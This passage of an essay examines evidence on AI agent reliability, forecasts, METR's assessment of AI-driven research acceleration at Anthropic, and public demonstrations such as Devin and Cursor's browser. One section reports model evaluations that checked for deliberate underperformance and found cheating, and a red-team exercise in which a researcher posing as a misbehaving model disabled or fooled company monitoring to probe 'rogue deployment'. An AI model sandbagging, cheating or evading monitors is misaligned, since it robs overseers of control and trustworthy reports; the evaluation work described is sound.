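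Slow adoption supports the case less directly. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, reports that agents arranged 500 food deliveries and four rides in a week when Uber handled 320 million trips. That is fewer than two per million trips. She also cites a review by the research firm Gartner in which less than 10% of business deployments of agents produced a "robust" return on investment. Australia's Commonwealth Bank reversed plans to cut 45 customer service jobs after its agents led to a surge in calls. Olson's counterexample is Meta's agent, Muse, which reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks.

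These figures are weaker evidence about ability than they seem. People may avoid ordering dinner through an agent because the app is already easy to use. Narayanan's framework predicts slow adoption even for excellent technology, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to do this for electricity. They gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and much more from reorganising their whole layout around the assembly line. If he is right, the economy will look much the same for years whether or not agents are reliable.

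Slow adoption counts against forecasts of rapid job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor titled a June 2026 essay "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job, and argues that agents do not shorten the rest, such as finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the product. The title's claim that AI won't replace software engineers is also a forecast, and it is bolder than anything in the reliability study.

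### How the forecasts turned out

In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to match a PhD student or an early-career professional within the year. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called 2025 "the year of AI agents". Marcus predicted on 1 January that companies would hype agents endlessly but that agents would be far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases".

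Marcus was closer to right in this exchange. An earlier Fortune (2025) article reports that industry researchers at an August summit on agents agreed the technology still had a long way to go. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, concluded that no kind of work other than programming got an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu. Karpathy later said that agents barely worked before December, even for programming.

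Part of the dispute was over what "agent" means. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard Karpathy deny it. He noticed that Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern, which was a more demanding definition than his own. Altman's forecast mentioned the output of companies, which is a stricter test than the existence of popular agents, but he gave no figure that would settle whether the forecast came true.

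On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. The record was then about five hours. She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after the model that held the previous record. She now guessed that the longest time horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year.

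The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not rely on it alone. METR's set contained 19 tasks that it judged would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also written a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), which would have taken people weeks or months. The 14 solved tasks are evidence against the strong sceptical claim, but the model's unreliability on ten of them supports the moderate one. Cotra doubted that METR could create enough hard tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, so it may never be clear whether her new forecast was right.

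In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company says it met the goal by its own metrics. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", which is a lower standard than the one Amodei had set for 2025. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

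OpenAI did publish some figures that help outsiders judge the claim. Its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn introduces this as three days of "research output", but the figure measures effort, and an agent can spend a day on an experiment that yields nothing. Two of OpenAI's other disclosures fit the word "intern". Even at the company that built the agents, more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

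In most of these cases, the person or company that made the forecast also judged the outcome.

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Who judged it, and by what measure |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Largely missed outside programming | Marcus and Newport, from products and users' reports |
| Marcus, January 2025: much hype and little reliability in 2025 | Largely right | Marcus, from products and users' reports; Karpathy later agreed about programming |
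| Karpathy, October 2025: a "decade of agents" | Too cautious for programming, open for other work | Karpathy, from his own use of agents |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Too low, in her view | Cotra, from METR's tasks and examples of large software projects |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025: a "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own metrics |

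The companies expected capable agents too soon when they predicted them for 2025, but the sceptics who extended their doubts far beyond that year overestimated how long progress would take. Karpathy's ten-year estimate has nine years left, and an agent that can replace an employee may well take that long. But his October interview was a very poor guide to programming in 2026.

### Which sceptical claims survive

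*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* is one of the best pieces of evidence against the strong claim, although Kapoor and Narayanan use it to argue for caution. For each of two unpublished research papers, agents received the central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Even so, the agents did days of engineering by themselves, which counts as long autonomous work.

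The strong claim is therefore false for programming and similar technical work. Marcus's deeper doubt, that language models can never support reliable agents, is still open, though it was easier to defend before December 2025. The evidence for the moderate claim is much stronger. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, and say the remaining difficulty is in research where success is hard to verify. OpenAI's figures on human intervention and Cotra's count of reliably solved tasks are consistent with this, and both come from people who expect rapid progress.

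The sceptics' timescales are harder to defend than their description of agents today. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, October 2026) calls some of the most ambitious attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds. The reliability study cannot establish that, because it covers only two settings and no unreleased models. If companies' unreleased models are much more reliable, the moderate claim could be right about every agent the public can test but already out of date inside the companies.

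## The case for settling the matter through independent access to companies

Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so they cannot find out whether those models are more reliable than the public ones. People who hold the third view argue that announcements and public tests will never settle this question. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, can check the figures it publishes about its own agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's independent tests of public models in November, but a company may already be using a newer model by the time anyone tests a public one. Tests of a released model also cannot measure how much its successor is speeding up the company's research.

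On this view, evaluators need access to a company's unreleased models, internal data and staff, in what is called a high-access assessment. Some of the people who run the companies support the idea. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei championed it in his September essay and named METR as a suitable evaluator, and that Altman said he supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

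The main test case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

### What METR could see

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. They also studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and employees' use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR that includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

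Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With that date, METR could place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. METR worked from Anthropic's records of the models' scores, so it could not check for itself how the models behave on long or badly specified tasks. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

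METR took no payment, but it accepted free tokens from Anthropic and used them mostly to analyse the data. It kept control of its methods and conclusions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this split, and the public still has no independent figure for it.

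### From an index to "around twice the rate"

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. A single benchmark is a poor record of long-term progress because models eventually get nearly everything right and the score stops rising. The index uses all the scores to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

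METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's notes on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling of the pace. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

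The result also depends on the comparison. The figure of 1.9 comes from comparing Anthropic's models only with its own earlier ones, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a less reliable guide to ability and the lower figure less meaningful. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's conclusion, and the public data do not show which is right.

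Including unreleased models made a real difference to the result. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the scores of internal models rule this out. The reader dprkay had Claude redraw the chart in several ways and reached the milder conclusion that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Both think the trend has become steeper, and the case for that is stronger with data that only Anthropic could supply, which is good evidence for the third view.

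METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks are those that a computer or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work.

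### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also thinks other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

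The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed, so even an evaluator with access to all of them would have had to choose between their accounts.

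In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. At first sight it also seems absurd next to a doubling of progress, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures may be compatible. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

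1. Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit a year. To get from two units to four, methods must now contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.
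2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more help every month. Cotra puts the speed-up that researchers need by now at about 10 times.

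That is close to the 12 in the polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and people are bad at estimating their own productivity. But the argument explains how a company's staff could feel transformed while its models improve only twice as fast.

METR's findings partly support both sides of the wider dispute. The acceleration supports the view that the public underestimates what agents are doing inside companies. Sceptics can point to METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, even at a company with strong reasons to use it that way. However, researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

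### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR was also free to publish its highest-level conclusions. However, it reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

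METR included a table of important evidence it had seen but could not describe. The table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (the gains from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

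Anthropic's reason is plausible. A rival would learn a lot from figures on how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving and what is holding them back, but an outsider needs the same figures to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Any company that took its competitors seriously would face this conflict, so Anthropic could not remove it by being more cooperative. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

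The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the index scores and argue about the trend, as dprkay did. But they cannot evaluate METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. They also have to trust METR's finding that no bottleneck blocks further acceleration, which may be the most consequential claim in the assessment.

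Full publication might not end the argument either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together. "Settle" is therefore too strong a word. Still, the access appears to have changed the evaluators' minds. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, but it reported one afterward.

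### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same access let METR compare a public statement with the private document behind it. In an August 2026 risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code going into its main products and systems, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

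METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

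The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97, and would probably not have guessed that the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. Chan and Huamani quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is direct evidence that a company's public account made its progress look slower than its private account did. It is a single case, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the private version to METR.

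The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

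In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it. That reading may be wrong, because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, and Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. The policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier period, and the acceleration could be less than twofold by that measure.

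METR had criticised an earlier report from the company without this level of access. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The section also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, and the review did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR could say in November which way the public version leaned because it had access to the private report, whereas in May it could say only that the argument was weak.

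### Other ways of looking inside

Outsiders have several other ways to learn about unreleased systems, and most of them demand less from the company.

| Route | What it can reveal | Who controls publication | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-access assessment | How fast a company's models are improving and why | The evaluator writes the conclusions; the company can remove evidence | Readers may get a conclusion without its basis |
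| Pre-release test | What one model can do shortly before launch | The evaluator, on terms agreed with the company | Staff may have used the model for weeks already |
| Reporting law | The company's own assessment of its risks | The company writes it; a government office receives it | A vague summary can satisfy the law |
| Staff who speak out | Facts the company would rather keep private | The employee and usually a journalist | The employee may see only part of the company |

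METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to read through the model's reasoning, partly to find out whether the model was deliberately scoring low. It probably was not, though the review found many cases of cheating. The test was independent, but METR still relied on OpenAI's word for facts that no test could establish. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

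Governments run such tests too. A written question in the British parliament and the minister's reply (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*) record that the country's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. But testing before deployment may still be quite late, since Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it.

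METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies as well as single models. The pilot was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The evaluators could test the companies' most capable internal models, which they did not do in the autumn. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts.

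The pilot examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thinks it would be very hard for current models to do the same. In a later three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in that company's monitoring as well. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not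 verified this.

Testing public products would not have uncovered those weaknesses. The pilot also had far fewer redactions than the autumn assessment. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. The difference in subject probably explains much of the difference in redactions. A company can fix holes in its monitoring after disclosing them, but it cannot take back a description of how it trains models so quickly.

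Disclosure laws do not depend on a company's invitation, but they require companies to reveal much less. The quarterly summaries required by California's SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the market, so it is less certain whether it covers a model that never leaves the company. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies send their model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. A company could meet these duties in good faith without giving any figure for how much its agents speed up its research. A regulator could expect little more precision than "Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2".

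Employees can reveal information that neither a law nor an invited evaluator would bring out. The sources in Mills's report did this, but they gave no scores that anyone could check. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks when they report a substantial danger to public safety. An engineer who knows only that the internal agents are twice as good as the public ones would have a weaker claim to that protection, even though this is the information outsiders want.

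### Access by invitation

METR needed Anthropic's permission to work inside the company. It acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. The available evidence does not suggest that it did so. METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing, and it said that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. However, a less scrupulous evaluator could have accepted the same terms and left out both points.

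Anthropic's motives are hard to judge. The company was preparing to sell shares during the assessment, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. The finding also supports Amodei's argument for slowing the industry down. Readers who suspect that Anthropic wanted this result cannot use the evidence to rule that out, because Anthropic controls most of it.

Some politicians want a right to see that evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment. The company had until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence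 Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the missing information, even with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. A confidential copy would address Anthropic's stated objection, provided the committee kept it secret. It would help everyone else less, because they would have to trust the committee's judgement as well as METR's.

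Mowshowitz would like the United States Congress to see the full report too, and backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic for it. A subpoena could obtain existing documents, but it would not put an evaluator inside the company to ask follow-up questions. In September, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had raised a broader possibility. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions for the companies, including whether they should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether the law should require such tests before release. Such a law would mean that testing released models no longer depended on an invitation from the company. To cover models that companies use only internally, it would have to apply from the day staff start using them.

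## What a demonstration can prove and what it cannot

Until outsiders have a right to inspect companies, the public will mostly learn about the newest agents from demonstrations. A demonstration is a success that somebody has chosen to show, whether as a video, a finished program or a written account. One genuine success, such as a machine-checked proof from an unreleased model, proves that an agent can do the task. But it is almost no evidence that the agent is reliable, because viewers do not know how any other attempts went.

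### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time. Each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so if the attempts are independent, all of 50 attempts fail with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The chance of at least one success to film is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Now suppose a rival's agent succeeds 95% of the time. After 50 attempts, its makers will almost certainly have a film too. The good agent is only 1.08 times as likely as the bad one to produce a film in that many attempts, so a viewer who could not tell beforehand which kind of agent a company had should be nearly as unsure after watching. If the viewer knew that the company had tried only once, the good agent would be 19 times as likely to produce a film, even though the footage could be identical.

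This can happen without any dishonesty. If 50 companies each give a weak agent one try, some will probably succeed and post the result, and the rest will have nothing to post. A company can also try 50 different tasks and show the one that worked.

For reliability, the problem is how much a perfect record proves. If an agent's true failure rate is p, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that fits such a record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

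(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. So after a hundred successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan want at least 99.9% accuracy for unsupervised high-stakes work, which would take about 3,000 successes in a row to show.

The shortcut doesn't work for very small n, so the exact formula is needed there. Even if the company tried only once and reported the result honestly, after one success the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. The bound also applies only to tasks like the ones in the record, so a hundred repaired login pages would not show that an agent can run a payroll system.

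### Gemini and Devin

Google's Gemini video of December 2023 is a well-known early case, though it showed a model answering questions rather than an agent at work. Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that the model had received only still images and typed prompts, not video or speech. In one scene Gemini identifies the material of a rubber duck after the person squeezes it, but a typed prompt had told the model that the duck squeaked. In another it seems to invent a geography game, but Google's staff had supplied the rules and some sample answers.

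Google published much of this on the day of the video in a separate blog post, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023). The post describes a game in which Gemini tracks a ball hidden under one of three cups. The staff first gave it the starting position and two worked examples. Chen admits that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors, but gives no failure rate. According to the trade magazine Assembly, Google's researchers picked the best interactions for the video.

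Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, quotes a Google vice-president who called the video "completely real" apart from some shortening. The prompts and answers were real, but the live conversation that made the video impressive was not. Google later removed the video from search results after an inquiry by an American advertising watchdog, which closed the case without ruling on the claims (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024). The blog post remained, with the video still viewable alongside it. The explanation should probably have accompanied the video from the start, since many people who watch a video never read the post behind it.

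In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). Wu wrote that the company had given Devin real jobs from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, "and it could do those too!" A video showed Devin getting a computer vision model to run and writing a report.

ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations* reports that a programmer, Carl Brown, then did the job himself in 36 minutes, after Devin had spent six hours and failed. Brown objected that the customer had asked for setup instructions rather than code, and that Devin seemed to be fixing errors in files it had written. A viewer could easily have mistaken those repairs for progress on the customer's problem. Few outsiders could test Devin at the time, because Cognition had a waiting list.

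After Devin went on general sale, the AI research lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks over about a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists all 20, with three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. Devin succeeded at the first two, moving data from a note-taking app into a spreadsheet and building a tracker for the positions of planets. If the team had stopped there, it could have published an honest and enthusiastic review, but Devin clearly succeeded at only one of the other 18 tasks. By the exact formula, two successes in two tasks are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%.

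Devin failed all five times it was asked to change an existing project. One of its other failures would have looked like a success on video, because the page it made seemed to display a new colour theme. The colours actually came from the default theme, and Devin's theme had no effect. Several of the tasks used Answer.AI's in-house tools, which Devin handled badly, so other companies might have had better results. But in *Testing Devin* (2024), a user at another AI company, Liquid AI, spent $212 on ten tasks and got one full success and one partial success.

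The test score in Cognition's own announcement was a much better guide to Devin's abilities than the video. Devin scored 13.86% on a random quarter of SWE-bench, the larger test from which SWE-bench Verified comes. It succeeded at three of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, or 15%. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and a sample of 20 is small, but a reader who relied on the score instead of the video would have had about the right expectations. Both trials tested an old version of Devin, and Cognition has since reported that the rate at which users accept Devin's proposed code changes doubled in a year.

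### A browser in a week

By January 2026 the demonstrations were far more ambitious. Michael Truell, chief executive of Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser in a week without human intervention. He wrote that the browser "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his post had more than six million views.

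Lin, the engineer in charge, explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that some agents planned the work, others wrote the code, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. The agents produced more than a million lines of code. Lin linked to the code but gave no instructions for building the browser and did not identify a version that worked.

Two days later a programmer tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, could not find one version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. The post proposed that such a claim should require, at minimum, a program that compiles and displays a trivial web page.

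Cursor added instructions within days. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. He took such glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine, which would have drawn the page correctly.

He later wrote in lumpa's thread on the forum Hacker News that the browser could be built all along, and that only the automatic checks on the public site were failing. This claim and the report of 100 broken versions may both be nearly right, though they seem to contradict each other. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the project, Lin says he let agents introduce small errors so that they would not have to wait for one another. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were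 saving thousands of changes an hour, so 100 versions might cover only a few minutes of work. Something could be broken at almost any moment even if agents fixed each error quickly. Cursor could have avoided the dispute by marking one version that compiled.

The claim of a week without human intervention holds up fairly well. Lin says nobody can steer a run once it starts, only stop it. But the human help came before the week that Cursor advertised. Lin had been experimenting since November, and he wrote that getting the agents to cooperate took extensive work on their prompts.

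Truell's other claim, that the browser's engine was "from-scratch", was too strong. A commenter, nindalf, found that the code relied on existing libraries for reading web pages and running JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. Lin confirmed that the agents had chosen nearly all the libraries. One agent had borrowed a JavaScript engine because other agents had not finished theirs. JavaScript was off when Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison.

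Cursor disclosed that it used "trillions of tokens" but not what they cost. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. The firm, which sells the tool it used for the analysis, rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of systems it sees. It estimated from the amount of code that people would have needed about 110 person-years to write it.

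That last figure is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. In late January, the programmer behind the first check built a rival browser with one agent in three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that it displays web pages with only 20,000 lines of code and no outside libraries in Rust, the programming language of both browsers. It may do less than Cursor's browser, but it suggests that much of Cursor's code was unnecessary and that a person guiding one agent can get a similar kind of result with far fewer resources than a swarm.

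### A compiler for $20,000

The compiler that Cotra cited when she withdrew her forecast came from Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, who had earlier tried Claude Code on CORE-Bench, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler for the programming language C. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in fees. The resulting compiler was 100,000 lines long, could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processors, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

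Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) described the supervision as minimal and warned of "key caveats", many of which Carlini had listed himself. The compiler cannot handle one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it uses GCC, a long-established compiler written by people, for that stage. Carlini calls this cheating. His demonstration video also relied on GCC's tools for the last steps of turning code into a program. Even with every optimisation on, the agents' compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with none. Carlini could not fix several of these faults because new changes kept breaking old features.

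Carlini is also candid that he did more than "without human intervention" suggests. The agents wrote the code, but he spent most of his effort on tests and feedback to keep them on track. When they tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault was in that remainder, and each agent could search a different part of the code. An expert had to intervene at that point, so the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate.

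The agents had no internet access, so they could not download a solution. But the source code of GCC and other compilers has been public for decades, and Opus 4.6 had very likely learned from some of it in training. The project shows that agents can build a large, working version of something that programmers understand well. It is much weaker evidence that they could design a new kind of program.

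Anthropic published the code, so outsiders could inspect it. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software. Lattner was generally impressed and saw the project as automating implementation, which makes human design decisions more important. His review covers code quality, so an independent run of the test suites would be a better check on the 99% figure.

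### What a company should disclose

These cases suggest five things that a demonstration needs before it can settle a claim:

- The number of attempts, including failures and abandoned tasks. Without it, viewers cannot tell a 5% agent from a 95% one.
- Human help before and during the run. This includes tests, hints and rescues as well as code.
- The cost, in money as well as tokens. A browser that costs millions and one that costs a few hundred dollars have very different uses.
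- Prior exposure to the solution, through training data, supplied examples or borrowed code.
- An artefact that others can run, with instructions and a version that works.

To judge whether an agent can do a task at all, readers mostly need to know what it produced, how much human help it had, and whether it had seen the task or something similar before. To judge whether it is reliable, they need the number of attempts, and to judge whether it can replace paid work, they need the cost.

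| Demonstration | Attempts | Human help | Cost | Prior exposure | Something to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
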